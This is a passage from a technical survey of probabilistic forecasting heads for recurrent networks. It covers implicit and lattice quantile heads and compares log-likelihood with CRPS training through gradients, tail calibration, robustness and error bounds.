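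This works for the same reason as sorting a fixed set of crossed quantiles. Sampling levels at random and ranking the results rearranges the function $\hat q$ into an increasing one, whose pinball integral is no higher than the original's. When quantiles cross, training therefore minimises an upper bound on half the CRPS of the distribution that the network samples from. But a user who asks the head directly for two quantiles can still get them in the wrong order.

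### Any-quantile training beyond IQN-RNN

Training at random quantile levels doesn't depend on the cosine embedding or on sampling. *Any-Quantile Probabilistic Forecasting of Short-Term Electricity Demand* (Smyl, Oreshkin and colleagues, 2024) applies it to two existing networks, producing the recurrent AQ-ESRNN and the non-recurrent AQ-NBEATS. AQ-ESRNN combines exponential smoothing with five recurrent layers. It takes a week of hourly demand and outputs the next 48 hours all at once at the requested quantile level.

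AQ-ESRNN receives the quantile level as a plain number at the input of every layer. Smyl and colleagues found that repeating the level this way improved the forecasts, but the whole network has to run again for every level. In IQN-RNN, the level enters only at the head, so one hidden state can be used for any number of levels. Smyl and colleagues also built a version of AQ-NBEATS in which the level enters only at the last of 10 to 30 blocks. They estimate that it needs 10 to 30 times less computation than the version that uses the level in every block.

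They also changed how training draws the levels. AQ-ESRNN had difficulty with quantiles near 0 and 1, which Smyl and colleagues attribute to activation functions that flatten out and pass back weak gradients there. They therefore draw levels from a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 0.3, which puts about 57% of the draws below 0.1 or above 0.9. A uniform distribution puts 20% there. The expected loss becomes a weighted integral,

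$$\int_0^1w(\alpha)\,L_\alpha(y,\hat q(\alpha))\,d\alpha,$$

where $w$ is the beta density. Because $w$ is positive at every level, the true quantile function still minimises the expected loss. The weights matter when the network cannot fit every level at once, and they tell it to sacrifice accuracy in the middle first. AQ-ESRNN can also cross, and its authors sort the quantiles after forecasting, which they report improves accuracy greatly.

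*Aurora-X* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, September 2026) uses an implicit head in a much larger model, a foundation model with 1.05 billion parameters built on attention instead of recurrence. The head embeds the quantile level with cosines, as IQN-RNN does, but adds the result to a projection of the state instead of multiplying. The sum then controls a shift, a scale and a gate in every layer of the head. Training draws several levels uniformly for each patch of future values and averages the pinball losses.

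Unlike IQN-RNN, Aurora-X forecasts all future steps in parallel, without feeding values back. A user can therefore get the 0.83-quantile of demand twelve days ahead directly, whereas IQN-RNN gives quantiles directly only for the next step and requires sample paths for anything later. However, quantiles obtained directly from Aurora-X can cross, because Wu and colleagues don't constrain their order and there is no sampling step to correct it.

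### Random levels without crossing

A head can accept any level and still guarantee the order if its output can only rise as the level rises. Erdmann, Bentsen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting of non-parametric CDFs with Deep Lattice Networks*, achieve this with lattices, which are lookup tables that interpolate between their entries. In the simplest case, with one feature $u$ and the level $\alpha$, both between 0 and 1, a lattice stores four numbers and computes

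$$(1-u)(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{00}+(1-u)\,\alpha\,\theta_{01}+u\,(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{10}+u\,\alpha\,\theta_{11}.$$

If $\theta_{01}\ge\theta_{00}$ and $\theta_{11}\ge\theta_{10}$, the output never falls as $\alpha$ increases, whatever the value of $u$. Training enforces such inequalities by resetting any weights that violate them to the nearest permitted values. No such constraint applies to the feature $u$, so the forecast can rise or fall with it.

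An LSTM encodes four days of solar radiation and weather data in a hidden state. An ensemble of small lattices then maps the hidden state and the quantile level to forecasts for each of the next 36 hours, without feeding any forecast back as input. Each lattice takes only a few entries of the hidden state, but all of them take the quantile level as an input.

The lattices must be small because a table with $k$ points along each of $D$ inputs has $k^D$ entries. Even with four inputs per lattice and 21 points along each, the 32 lattices needed for a hidden state of 128 numbers would hold more than six million entries. Erdmann and colleagues report that one forward pass takes more than two seconds on a laptop, and each pass yields only one quantile level. In their test, an unconstrained network with random levels produced crossing quantiles 3.1% of the time, and its forecasts were about as accurate.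 The lattice needs a lot of computation to guarantee that quantiles don't cross, while sorting them would remove the same crossings with almost no extra computation.

They criticise the incremental design because it interpolates between a few trained levels and so only approximates the full distribution. But a lattice also interpolates linearly between stored points. The designs differ in how many points they use and in whether the training loss covers the levels between them, as Park and colleagues' CRPS integral does.

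### The three heads compared

| | Spline (SQF-RNN) | Incremental (IQF and ISQF) | Implicit (IQN-RNN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the head outputs at each step | Intercept, $L$ widths and $L$ slopes | $K$ quantiles for IQF; about $K+2S$ numbers for ISQF with $S$ extra knots | One value for each level requested |
| CRPS in training | Exact | Exact | Estimated from random levels |
| Crossing | Impossible | Impossible | Possible in raw quantiles, absent from sampled ones |
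| Tails | End at finite values | Exponential or generalised Pareto | End at finite values, with a learned shape |
| Density | Constant on each piece | Constant between levels, parametric in the tails | None in explicit form |

IQN-RNN can learn a long tail but not an infinite one, even though its implicit head has no knots to limit it. For a given hidden state, the head's output is a continuous function of the quantile level from 0 to 1, and any continuous function on that interval has a largest and a smallest value.

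One could compute a density for the implicit head from the slope of $\hat q$ with respect to the level, but the slope is negative where quantiles cross, so the result is meaningless there.

### Reasons to learn the whole function

As with fixed quantiles, the modeller doesn't have to choose a distribution family, and one network can forecast items with very different demand. The forecast distribution can also change shape from one step to the next, for example from one peak on ordinary days to two on a day when a strike might go ahead.

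Learning the whole quantile function, rather than a fixed set of quantiles, lets a user choose the level after training, so a newsvendor whose costs change can keep the same network. According to Park and colleagues, this saves 10 to 60 minutes of retraining per run. That is modest for one model on one dataset, but it matters more for a retailer whose products each have their own ratio of costs.

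Like DeepAR, SQF-RNN and IQN-RNN can generate sample paths for uses such as forecasting total demand over several weeks. As with DeepAR, sampling adds computation, and errors can compound from step to step. Kan and colleagues proposed multivariate quantile functions to describe several steps jointly without feeding forecasts back into the model.

Another advantage is that these heads minimise the CRPS, which forecasting studies often use to rank models. A model tends to look best on the score it was trained for, which helps these heads in such rankings but is also a reason to check them with other measures.

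An explicit quantile function also lets a modeller add other goals to the loss. Van Belle and colleagues use this to make successive forecasts for the same date more stable. The distance between two forecasts is easy to measure from their quantile functions $Q$ and $Q'$ as the average gap between them,

$$W_1=\int_0^1|Q(\alpha)-Q'(\alpha)|\,d\alpha,$$

which mathematicians call the 1-Wasserstein distance. If today's forecast is five units higher than yesterday's at every level, the distance is 5.

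Their model, StableSQF, forecasts each training window twice, from starting points one step apart. It minimises a weighted sum of the average CRPS and the distance between the two forecasts over the steps they share, with a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 balancing the two terms. The modeller can also penalise changes in the upper quantiles more heavily if those determine stock levels. StableSQF uses fully connected blocks rather than a recurrent network. Each block outputs a spline, and the forecast is the sum of these splines. Its quantiles cannot cross, because a sum of non-decreasing functions is non-decreasing. The comparison between forecasts requires a model that predicts several steps directly, as StableSQF does, because an autoregressive network such as SQF-RNN produces quantile functions only for the next step during training, which leaves two successive forecasts with no future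 steps in common.

Van Belle and colleagues argue for stable forecasts using a simulated newsvendor who can place an order three periods ahead and revise it twice, at rising cost. Two artificial forecasters had practically the same CRPS at every horizon, but one's forecasts approached the truth from one side while the other's jumped from side to side. A newsvendor who ordered early and revised earned more with the steadier forecasts, by about 1% at a high profit margin and 2 to 3.5% at a low one. A newsvendor who waited until the last moment earned nothing extra from them. The simulation shows that the CRPS can miss differences in stability that affect profit. It does not test StableSQF, which in separate experiments made forecasts more stable with little loss of accuracy.

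### Where the spline ends

The most obvious weakness of a linear spline is that it assigns zero probability to values beyond its ends. Where the ends lie depends on the loss, and the CRPS does little to push them outward. Suppose the outcomes follow a standard normal distribution and the spline has a single piece, so that the forecast is uniform. The uniform forecast with the lowest expected CRPS runs from −1.55 to 1.55. About 12% of outcomes fall outside that range, yet the forecast's expected CRPS is 0.568, less than 1% worse than the 0.564 of the true distribution.

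More pieces help because a steep last piece can reach far into the tail while the others follow the bulk of the data. The ends still fall short of the most extreme outcomes, and training corrects them only weakly. This hardly matters when planning for an ordinary service level of 90% or 95%, but sizing a flood barrier requires a different output head.

Park and colleagues address this by attaching tails, which reintroduces a parametric assumption. They can argue that the assumption now covers only the outermost 1% at each end, where a purely data-driven head would have almost no data to learn from. A wrong tail family then distorts the extreme quantiles but, unlike a wrong normal distribution, does not widen the 90% interval. Park and colleagues found that the best outermost levels vary by dataset, but that the heads behave reasonably as long as those levels lie below 0.1 and above 0.9.

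The spline's finite endpoints are even an advantage in an autoregressive network, where each sample is fed back as input. A spline cannot produce the enormous values that a heavy-tailed Student-t head occasionally does, so a single sample is less likely to ruin the rest of its path.

### How many knots

A spline with too few pieces smooths over real features of the distribution, while one with many pieces has more freedom than training can use well. Park and colleagues attribute this difficulty to the learned knot positions, and the spline formula offers a possible explanation. Moving knot $d_l$ changes the quantile function in proportion to the change in slope at that knot, $\beta_l-\beta_{l-1}$. If the two neighbouring slopes are equal, the knot's position has no effect and its gradient is zero. Many different sets of knots then describe the same function, and the gradient does not push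 these knots toward places where a bend would help.

The usual remedy is to fix the knot positions in advance and learn only the heights or slopes. IQF does this, and Van Belle and colleagues chose fixed knots for StableSQF after preliminary experiments also favoured them. The modeller then has to decide where the distribution needs detail, but a poor choice of knots does less harm than a poor choice of distribution family. ISQF keeps some movable knots between the fixed ones and generally needs more tuning as a result. Its results improved when Park and colleagues trained it for 200 epochs instead of 100.

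IQN-RNN has no knots to choose, but its other settings, such as the number of cosines and the size of the final network, limit how sharply the quantile function can bend.

### A noisy loss

Sampling levels at random makes the implicit head's training loss noisier than the exact CRPS. In the example with slopes 1 and 3 and an outcome of 1.25, the exact CRPS is 0.354. Twice the pinball loss at a single random level has a standard deviation of 0.25 and ranges from 0 (at level 0.75) to 0.75 (at the median).

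One such draw would give a poor estimate of the score, but a training step averages thousands. Gouttes and colleagues use batches of 256 windows, and on hourly data each window has 24 steps to forecast, so each update uses at least 6,144 independent levels. If every outcome contributed as much noise as the one in the example, the average would have a standard deviation of about 0.003, or 1% of the score. The outcomes vary far more from batch to batch, and that variation would be present even with an exact loss.

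The noise is a greater concern in the tails, where an update may contain few relevant quantile levels. Of 6,144 uniform draws, only about six lie above 0.999, and at each of those levels the outcome exceeds the true quantile less than one time in a thousand. Drawing more levels in the tails, as Smyl and colleagues do, reduces the shortage of levels, but neither this nor computing the CRPS exactly increases the number of extreme outcomes in the data.

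## What log-likelihood and the CRPS reward when the model is wrong

A network can be trained on the CRPS without a flexible quantile function. It can keep DeepAR's Gaussian head, which outputs a mean and a standard deviation, and minimise the closed formula for the CRPS of a normal distribution instead of the log score. If the outcomes are normal given the past, both losses lead to the same forecasts as the amount of data grows.

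In practice the parametric family is nearly always somewhat wrong, so no setting of the weights gives the true distribution. Training finds the member of the family closest to the true distribution, but log-likelihood and the CRPS measure closeness differently. The log score's divergence depends on the ratio of the true density to the forecast density, so it grows without limit where the forecast density is far too small. The CRPS's divergence depends on the gap between the two distribution functions, which is never more than 1 at any point.

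With few data, maximum likelihood and CRPS minimisation give different fits even when the distribution family is right. Given two observations at −1 and 1, maximum likelihood fits a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and minimising the CRPS gives 1.20. For two random draws from a normal distribution, the fitted standard deviation averages 56% of the true value under maximum likelihood and 68% under the CRPS, so both fits are overconfident on average.

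### The gradients of a Gaussian head

Write $z=(y-\mu)/\sigma$ for the standardised error. Differentiating the log score gives

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{LogS}}{\partial\mu}=-\frac z\sigma,\qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{LogS}}{\partial\sigma}=\frac{1-z^2}\sigma.$$

The CRPS is $\sigma$ times the bracket $z(2\Phi(z)-1)+2\varphi(z)-1/\sqrt\pi$. The derivative of the bracket with respect to $z$ is just $2\Phi(z)-1$, because the terms that contain $\varphi$ cancel. It follows that

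$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{CRPS}}{\partial\mu}=1-2\Phi(z),\qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{CRPS}}{\partial\sigma}=2\varphi(z)-\frac1{\sqrt\pi}.$$

The CRPS gradient for the mean lies between −1 and 1, and the one for the standard deviation lies between −0.56 and 0.23. The log score's gradients have no such limits. The gradients of the two scores compare as follows when $\sigma=1$. A negative entry means that training raises the parameter.

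| Standardised error | Log score, mean | Log score, sd | CRPS, mean | CRPS, sd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.23 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −0.68 | −0.08 |
| 2 | −2 | −3 | −0.95 | −0.46 |
| 10 | −10 | −99 | −1.00 | −0.56 |

Under the log score, the gradient with respect to the standard deviation is 99 times as large in magnitude for an outcome ten standard deviations from the mean as for an outcome at the mean. Under the CRPS, it is 2.4 times as large. An outlier still widens a CRPS-trained forecast, but hardly more than an outcome two standard deviations from the mean does.

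The gradients also differ when the predicted standard deviation is close to zero. Suppose a series of zeros has taught the network to forecast $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=0.01$, and the next outcome is 1. The log score's gradients are −10,000 for the mean and about −1,000,000 for the standard deviation, large enough to ruin the network's weights in one step unless the program clips them. The CRPS's gradients are −1 and −0.56, which avoid this risk but correct the forecast slowly. A softplus output slows the correction further by multiplying the gradient for $\sigma$ by about 0.01.

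If the zeros continue instead, the log score keeps falling towards minus infinity as $\sigma$ shrinks, while the CRPS cannot fall below zero. Both losses penalise a variance that is too small for the errors. Squared error on sampled forecasts does not. Frion and colleagues added a likelihood term to their training loss because the other terms alone would have shrunk the variance to zero.

The predicted standard deviation $\sigma$ also affects how quickly the network learns the mean. For a small error $e=y-\mu$, the gradient with respect to the mean is $-e/\sigma^2$ under the log score and about $-0.8\,e/\sigma$ under the CRPS. If the network predicts a standard deviation of 10 for holiday weeks and 1 for ordinary weeks, the same error contributes a hundredth as much to the gradient in a holiday week under the log score and a tenth as much under the CRPS. The log score's weighting is efficient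 if holiday sales are that noisy. If they instead follow a pattern that the network has not yet learned, the large standard deviation removes most of the gradient that would help it learn the pattern. Optimisers that rescale the overall gradient, such as Adam, do not remove this imbalance between weeks.

### How far the robustness goes

In *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences*, Ghosh and Jana (2026) prove that networks trained by maximum likelihood with light-tailed noise have an unbounded influence function, so a tiny share of bad data can change the fitted network by any amount. They add that training on the absolute error, whose gradient is bounded, does not fully solve the problem, because extreme inputs can still distort the fit.

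They did not test the CRPS, but the same objection applies to it. The CRPS bounds the gradient at the network's output, but backpropagation then multiplies that gradient by the inputs. In an autoregressive forecaster, a faulty sales figure is the outcome at one step and an input at the next, so the loss limits only its effect as an outcome.

A likelihood can be robust as well if its density has heavy tails. For a Student-t distribution with $k$ degrees of freedom, the gradients are

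$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{LogS}}{\partial\mu}=-\frac1\sigma\,\frac{(k+1)z}{k+z^2},\qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{LogS}}{\partial\sigma}=\frac1\sigma\left[1-\frac{(k+1)z^2}{k+z^2}\right].$$

For a Student-t with $k=3$ degrees of freedom, $\sigma=1$ and an outlier at $z=(y-\mu)/\sigma=10$, the gradients of the negative log-likelihood with respect to $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are −0.39 and −2.9, compared with −10 and −99 for the normal. The outlier moves the mean less than it would under the Gaussian CRPS, whose gradient with respect to $\mu$ is about −1. Most current DeepAR implementations default to a Student-t head, so the concern that the likelihood is more sensitive to outliers than the CRPS applies mainly to Gaussian heads.

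Ghosh and Jana propose a third option, a loss that weights each outcome by the forecast density at that point, raised to a power $\beta$. At $\beta=0$ it is the log score. For $0 < \beta \le 1$, they prove that almost half the data can be corrupt before the fit breaks down completely. This protection is desirable when the outliers are typing errors, but not when they are real surges in demand that the forecast should reflect.

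### Two wrong models

In the example from the section on DeepAR, 98% of outcomes come from a standard normal distribution and 2% from a normal distribution with standard deviation 10. Fitting a single normal distribution to these outcomes gives a standard deviation of 1.73 by maximum likelihood and 1.04 by minimising the CRPS.

In a second example, the outcome comes from one of three normal distributions with means −3, 0 and 3, chosen with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Each has a standard deviation of 0.4. This could describe a battery that is usually charging, idle or discharging. The best single normal distribution has mean 0 under both losses. Its standard deviation is 2.36 under the likelihood and 2.61 under the CRPS, so the CRPS fit is now the wider one.

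| Share of outcomes inside | Outliers, likelihood | Outliers, CRPS | Clusters, likelihood | Clusters, CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% interval | 74% | 51% | 40% | 40% |
| 80% interval | 96% | 80% | 71% | 89% |
| 90% interval | 98% | 90% | 99% | 100% |
| 99% interval | 98.7% | 97.7% | 100% | 100% |

The gradients explain both results. The log-likelihood is highest when the average of $z^2$ equals 1, so the fitted standard deviation is the root-mean-square error, which rare large errors dominate. The CRPS is optimal when the average of $\varphi(z)$ equals $1/(2\sqrt\pi)$, and rare outliers barely change that average. The cluster example has no outliers, but at a standard deviation of 2.36 the outer clusters lie about 1.3 standard deviations from the centre. Under the CRPS, their combined effect is to push the fitted standard deviation up more than the middle cluster pushes it down.

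With rare outliers, the CRPS fit's intervals have nearly the right coverage up to the 90% level. With clusters, neither fit is calibrated. The 80% interval is too narrow under one loss and too wide under the other, and both 50% intervals contain only the middle cluster. The ends of the 80% intervals, at 3.02 and 3.35, fall inside the outer clusters, so a small difference in standard deviation produces a large difference in coverage.

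The log score also shows more clearly than the CRPS that the normal distribution is wrong. In the cluster example, the expected CRPS is 1.34 for the true distribution and 1.37 for the best normal distribution, which is less than 3% higher. The expected log score is 1.59 for the true distribution and 2.28 for the best normal, so the true density at a typical outcome is about twice the normal density. A modeller who compared a mixture head with a Gaussian head by CRPS alone might conclude that the mixture was not worth the added complexity.

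The likelihood fit also helps users who need totals, because it matches the mean and variance of the data even when the assumed distribution family is wrong, and so gives roughly the right spread for a total. In the outlier example, the total over 52 independent weeks has a standard deviation of 12.4. Paths sampled from the likelihood fit reproduce this value, but paths from the CRPS fit give 7.5, and their 90% interval for the total would cover only about 70% of outcomes.

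### Which errors cost more

Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, studied forecasts that are wrong by the same factor in opposite directions. If the outcome is standard normal, doubling the forecast's standard deviation raises the expected log score by 0.32 from its optimum, while halving it raises the score by 0.81. The expected CRPS rises by 0.092 for doubling and 0.046 for halving. A forecaster who can't avoid an error of this size therefore does better with too wide a forecast under the log score and too narrow a one under the CRPS.

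For the CRPS this holds for every family of distributions that differ only in scale, and the proof is short. Let $G$ be the true distribution, $G_\sigma$ the same distribution stretched by a factor $\sigma>1$, and $d$ the expected excess score. The integral $\int(F-G)^2dx$ does not change when the two distributions swap places, and it grows by the factor $\sigma$ when both are stretched by $\sigma$. Therefore

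$$d(G_\sigma,G)=d(G,G_\sigma)=\sigma\,d(G_{1/\sigma},G).$$

The CRPS penalizes doubling the spread exactly twice as much as halving it. The log score has no such general rule. It penalizes overestimating the scale less than underestimating it for normal, exponential and gamma distributions, but penalizes both errors equally for the Cauchy distribution. For the rate of a Poisson distribution, it penalizes underestimation less.

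Buchweitz and colleagues found the same asymmetry in real forecasts when they ranked ten leading forecasters of weekly US COVID-19 deaths by both scores. The four with the widest forecasts ranked on average two places better under the log score than under the CRPS, and the four with the narrowest ranked on average 1.75 places better under the CRPS. The leading entries in the M5 retail sales competition showed a similar pattern. Choosing a model by the log score therefore tends to favour wider forecasts than choosing by the CRPS.

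Despite this result, CRPS training does not always give narrower forecasts, as the three clusters show. The theorem compares two given forecasts from the correct family, whereas training searches a whole family that may not contain the true distribution.

The asymmetry also affects forecasters who expect conditions to change. Suppose the training data are standard normal, and the standard deviation then either doubles or halves with equal probability. Among normal forecasts centred at zero, the expected log score is lowest at a standard deviation of 1.46 and the expected CRPS at 1.15. Both scores favour a forecast wider than the training value of 1, but the log score does so much more strongly.

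### One regression, two losses

Fitting weather forecasts by CRPS goes back to *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation* (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, 2005), which used a regression to correct the output of weather models. *Estimation Methods for Nonhomogeneous Regression Models* (Gebetsberger, Messner and colleagues, 2018) says that Gneiting and colleagues found that maximum likelihood produced forecasts that were too wide, and that many later studies also reported sharper and better calibrated forecasts from the CRPS.

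To find out why, Gebetsberger and colleagues forecast temperature at 11 places in central Europe, from 6 to 96 hours ahead, using an ensemble of 50 weather-model runs. The forecast mean was linear in the ensemble mean and the time of year, and the log of the forecast scale was linear in the log of the ensemble's standard deviation. They fitted this regression with normal, logistic and Student-t distributions, using both losses for each, and tested it on held-out data. They had 581,076 pairs of forecasts and observations in all.

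At one Alpine site, the normal distribution had narrower 90% intervals at every lead time when fitted by CRPS than when fitted by log-likelihood. At some lead times, the log-likelihood intervals contained too many outcomes and the CRPS intervals too few. With a Student-t distribution, the two losses gave almost the same forecasts, which were much better calibrated than those from the normal distribution.

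Across all sites and lead times, replacing the normal distribution with a Student-t lowered the CRPS in 80% of cases for CRPS-trained models and 86% for likelihood-trained ones. It lowered the log score in 93% and 97% of cases, respectively. The earlier advantage of CRPS training thus came largely from the normal distribution's tails being too light.

Based on this result, Gebetsberger and colleagues suggest that if the two losses give clearly different fits with plenty of data, the distribution family is probably wrong. This test requires one extra training run, but it is less conclusive for a recurrent network because two runs with the same loss also differ. The regression had no hidden state and only a handful of coefficients, so its results are better evidence of how the losses behave than of how much the choice of loss matters in a large network.

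### No guarantee of calibration

A proper score rewards both calibration and sharpness, so when the assumed distribution family is wrong, a model can score best by giving up some calibration for more sharpness. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, constructed a case where this happens even though a calibrated forecast is available.

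Wessel and colleagues drew $\mu$ uniformly between −3 and 3 and the outcome from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance 1. The first forecaster was a version of the unfocused forecaster described earlier and had the right coverage at every level. The second got the upper half of the distribution right but was too spread out below $\mu$. They then looked for the weighted average of the two forecasts with the lowest log score over 100,000 outcomes. The best mixture gave the first forecaster a weight of 0.72. It scored 1.52, against 1.53 for the first forecaster alone and 1.58 for the second, but it was not calibrated.

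Training a Gaussian head with the CRPS secures one small part of calibration if the mean has a free intercept. The gradient for that intercept is zero at the optimum, so the average of $1-2\Phi(z)$ over the training data is zero, and the average of $\Phi(z)$ is 0.5. The outcomes can still all lie close to their forecast medians or far out in the tails. Recalibration after training can correct such errors without changing the loss function.

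### The CRPS and the tails

The strongest argument against the CRPS is that it can give a good score to a forecast that greatly underestimates the chance of rare events. In the outlier example, the normal distribution fitted by CRPS has an expected score within 0.1% of the true distribution's. Yet its probability of an outcome more than 5 units from zero is about 1 in 700,000, when the true probability is 1 in 81. The likelihood fit gives 1 in 265, which is still too low but far closer. The CRPS penalizes this error so little because it depends on squared differences between cumulative probabilities. In the tail, where the true probability is about 0.01 and the forecast's is near zero, the squared difference is only about 0.0001.

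Wessel and colleagues observed this insensitivity in forecasts of wind speed at 124 British weather stations, 72 hours ahead. They trained the same neural network 100 times on the CRPS, with different random starting weights. The networks had almost identical scores and nearly the same overall calibration, but above 10 or 12.5 metres per second some were reasonably calibrated and others badly miscalibrated, a difference that choosing the network with the lowest CRPS would not have detected.

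One reply is to change the weights in the score. The threshold-weighted CRPS multiplies the integrand by a function $w$ that the modeller chooses:

$$\mathrm{twCRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^\infty w(x)\left(F(x)-\mathbf 1\{y\le x\}\right)^2dx.$$

If $w$ is 1 above a threshold $t$ and 0 below it, the score does not depend on the shape of the forecast below $t$. Wessel and colleagues therefore add $\gamma$ times this score to the ordinary CRPS, which gives a weight of 1 below $t$ and $1+\gamma$ above it. The sum is still strictly proper, so if the family contains the true distribution, minimizing the expected score still recovers it.

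Multiplying the log score by $w(y)$ would reward a forecaster for moving all the probability above $t$. The censored likelihood avoids this by scoring outcomes above $t$ with $-\log f(y)$ and outcomes below it with $-\log F(t)$, so the forecaster also has to get the probability of exceeding $t$ right.

The other reply is to penalise miscalibration in the tail directly. Wessel and colleagues call a forecaster tail calibrated at $t$ if outcomes exceed $t$ as often as forecast and if those that do are spread evenly over the levels of the forecast's upper tail,

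$$F_t(x)=\frac{F(x)-F(t)}{1-F(t)},\qquad x\ge t.$$

For the $n_t$ outcomes above $t$, they compute the values $F_t(y)$ and sort them as $z_{(1)}\le\dots\le z_{(n_t)}$. The penalty is

$$\frac1{n_t}\sum_{i=1}^{n_t}\left|O_t\,z_{(i)}-\frac i{n_t}\right|,$$

where $O_t$ is the number of exceedances divided by the number that the forecasts implied. The penalty is close to zero for the true distribution when there are enough data. It needs a group of extreme outcomes, however, and at a threshold exceeded 2.5% of the time, a batch of 256 contains only about six.

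Wessel and colleagues tried both remedies on three wind-speed models with a threshold of 12.5 metres per second, roughly the 97.5th percentile. A linear regression and a neural network each output a normal distribution cut off at zero, and a second neural network generated samples. The table gives the improvement on later data over plain CRPS training, with $\gamma=5$. For the two networks, the figures compare averages over 100 runs.

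| Model | Added to the CRPS | CRPS | Overall calibration | Tail calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Weighted CRPS | −0.09% | −14% | +45% |
| Linear regression | Tail penalty | −4.77% | −187% | +65% |
| Neural network | Weighted CRPS | −0.11% | +10% | +49% |
| Neural network | Tail penalty | −0.12% | −16% | +2% |
| Generative network | Weighted CRPS | −0.15% | +1% | +49% |
| Generative network | Tail penalty | −0.98% | −42% | +57% |

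The weighted CRPS nearly halved the tail error of all three models with almost no loss of accuracy. The tail penalty reduced tail error further for two of them but made overall calibration much worse. The linear model's 187% deterioration is so large partly because the model was well calibrated to begin with. In absolute terms, its tail improved by more than the rest of its distribution got worse. The penalty barely helped the neural network on average, because it improved the runs with bad tails but added noise to those that were already good.

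These results make the weighted CRPS a sensible first choice for a forecaster who cares about high values, although they come from one weather variable and none of the models was recurrent. Neither remedy adds observations of extreme values, and Wessel and colleagues had too few to test higher thresholds.

### The scale of the series

Training on the raw CRPS, unlike the log score, gives the most weight to the largest series. A retailer may want this weighting, since an error of 100 batteries costs more than an error of one spare part. The weighting is harmful when every series matters equally or when the units are arbitrary, as with temperatures in one column and pressures in another.

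Dividing each series' loss by a scale taken from its history, as StableSQF does, removes this weighting. Dividing by the forecast's own standard deviation instead would make the score improper. If outcomes are standard normal, the correct forecast would score 0.56 on average, but a forecaster could bring that down towards 0.23 by reporting an ever larger standard deviation.

Dividing the loss by a single number for each series does not correct for changes in scale within the series. Suppose all observations share an unknown mean, but half have a known standard deviation of 1 and the other half a known standard deviation of 10. Estimating the mean by minimizing the CRPS then gives a variance 75% higher than maximum likelihood does, because the noisy half gets too much weight. Dividing each observation's loss by its standard deviation reduces the difference to 5%. For sales that are much more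 volatile before Christmas, a divisor that varies with the season might help.

### What the CRPS costs when the family is right

That last 5% is the price of the CRPS even with equal noise. For a large number $n$ of observations from a normal distribution, the variances of the estimates are:

| Estimate | Maximum likelihood | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\sigma^2/n$ | $1.047\,\sigma^2/n$ |
| Standard deviation | $0.5\,\sigma^2/n$ | $0.619\,\sigma^2/n$ |

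Minimizing the CRPS takes 24% more data than maximum likelihood to estimate the standard deviation equally precisely. Gebetsberger and colleagues simulated 5,000 observations from a logistic distribution and repeated this 1,000 times. When they fitted a logistic model, both losses recovered the true coefficients, and the likelihood estimates varied slightly less. When they fitted a normal distribution to the same data, the likelihood gave a larger scale than the CRPS.

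For a company with millions of sales records, this loss of efficiency is minor compared with the forecast errors that the wrong distributional family can cause. It matters more for a small collection of short series whose distribution the modeller knows well, so the likelihood is the better choice there.

### Error bounds for CRPS training

Theory also limits how far a CRPS-trained model can fall short with a finite sample. Dombry and Zaoui (2024), in *Distributional regression*, split the model's excess score into two parts. The approximation error is the gap between the true distribution and the best member of the family, and no amount of data reduces it. The estimation error is the gap between that best member and the fitted model. For a model with $K$ parameters and $n$ observations, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the estimation error is at most

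$$\sqrt{\frac{64\,(\beta_1^2+\beta_2^2)\,\log(2n^K/\delta)}{n}}$$

once $n$ is large enough. Here $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ limit how heavy the tails of the outcomes and of the forecasts' average absolute values can be. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$.

The theorem assumes that tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, that the parameters stay within a bounded region, and that a small change in the parameters changes the forecast only slightly. It also requires the pairs of inputs and outcomes to be independent and come from the same distribution. Sales data violate the independence assumption, as they do for Park and colleagues' bound, and overlapping training windows share outcomes, so the theorem does not directly cover a recurrent forecaster.

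The bound would be too loose to be useful there anyway. With $\beta_1=\beta_2=1$, a small network of 10,000 weights and a million independent observations, it is 4.2, while a correct forecast of a standard normal outcome has an expected CRPS of 0.56. For outcomes with heavier tails, Dombry and Zaoui prove a slower rate of $n^{-p/(2(p+K))}$, where $p$ is the number of finite moments. With $K=10{,}000$ weights and $p=4$, the exponent is about −0.0002, so more data would hardly lower the bound.

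Their result on model selection is more practical. If a modeller trains $M$ models and keeps the one with the lowest CRPS on $N$ separate observations, the bound on how much worse it is than the best of them grows only with $\sqrt{\log(2M/\delta)/N}$. Going from 10 candidates to 100 raises this bound by 18% at $\delta=0.05$, so trying many distribution families on a large validation set carries little risk. This theorem also requires independent observations.

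Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2022), in *Distributional regression and its evaluation with the CRPS*, drop the parametric family and ask how fast any method can learn. They consider inputs with $d$ components and distributions that change smoothly with the input, with smoothness $h$ between 0 and 1. In the worst case, the excess CRPS of the best possible method shrinks like

$$n^{-2h/(2h+d)}.$$

The squared error in ordinary regression falls at the same rate, so learning a whole distribution is no harder in this sense than learning its mean. A simple method that averages over similar past cases achieves this rate. With $h=1$ and one input, eight times as much data cuts the error to a quarter. With 20 inputs, such as the last 20 weeks of sales, halving the error takes about 2,000 times as much data. A recurrent network can do better only if the series have more structure than smoothness. These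 bounds likewise assume independent observations. They justify training on the CRPS but don't show that it beats the log score, because neither paper analyses maximum likelihood.

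## Comparisons of output heads on the same network

Most experiments that change a recurrent forecaster's output head also change its loss, because a Student-t head is usually trained with the likelihood and a spline head with the CRPS. An experimenter can separate the two effects by training two different heads on the CRPS, or by training one head on each loss in turn.

### Recovering a known distribution

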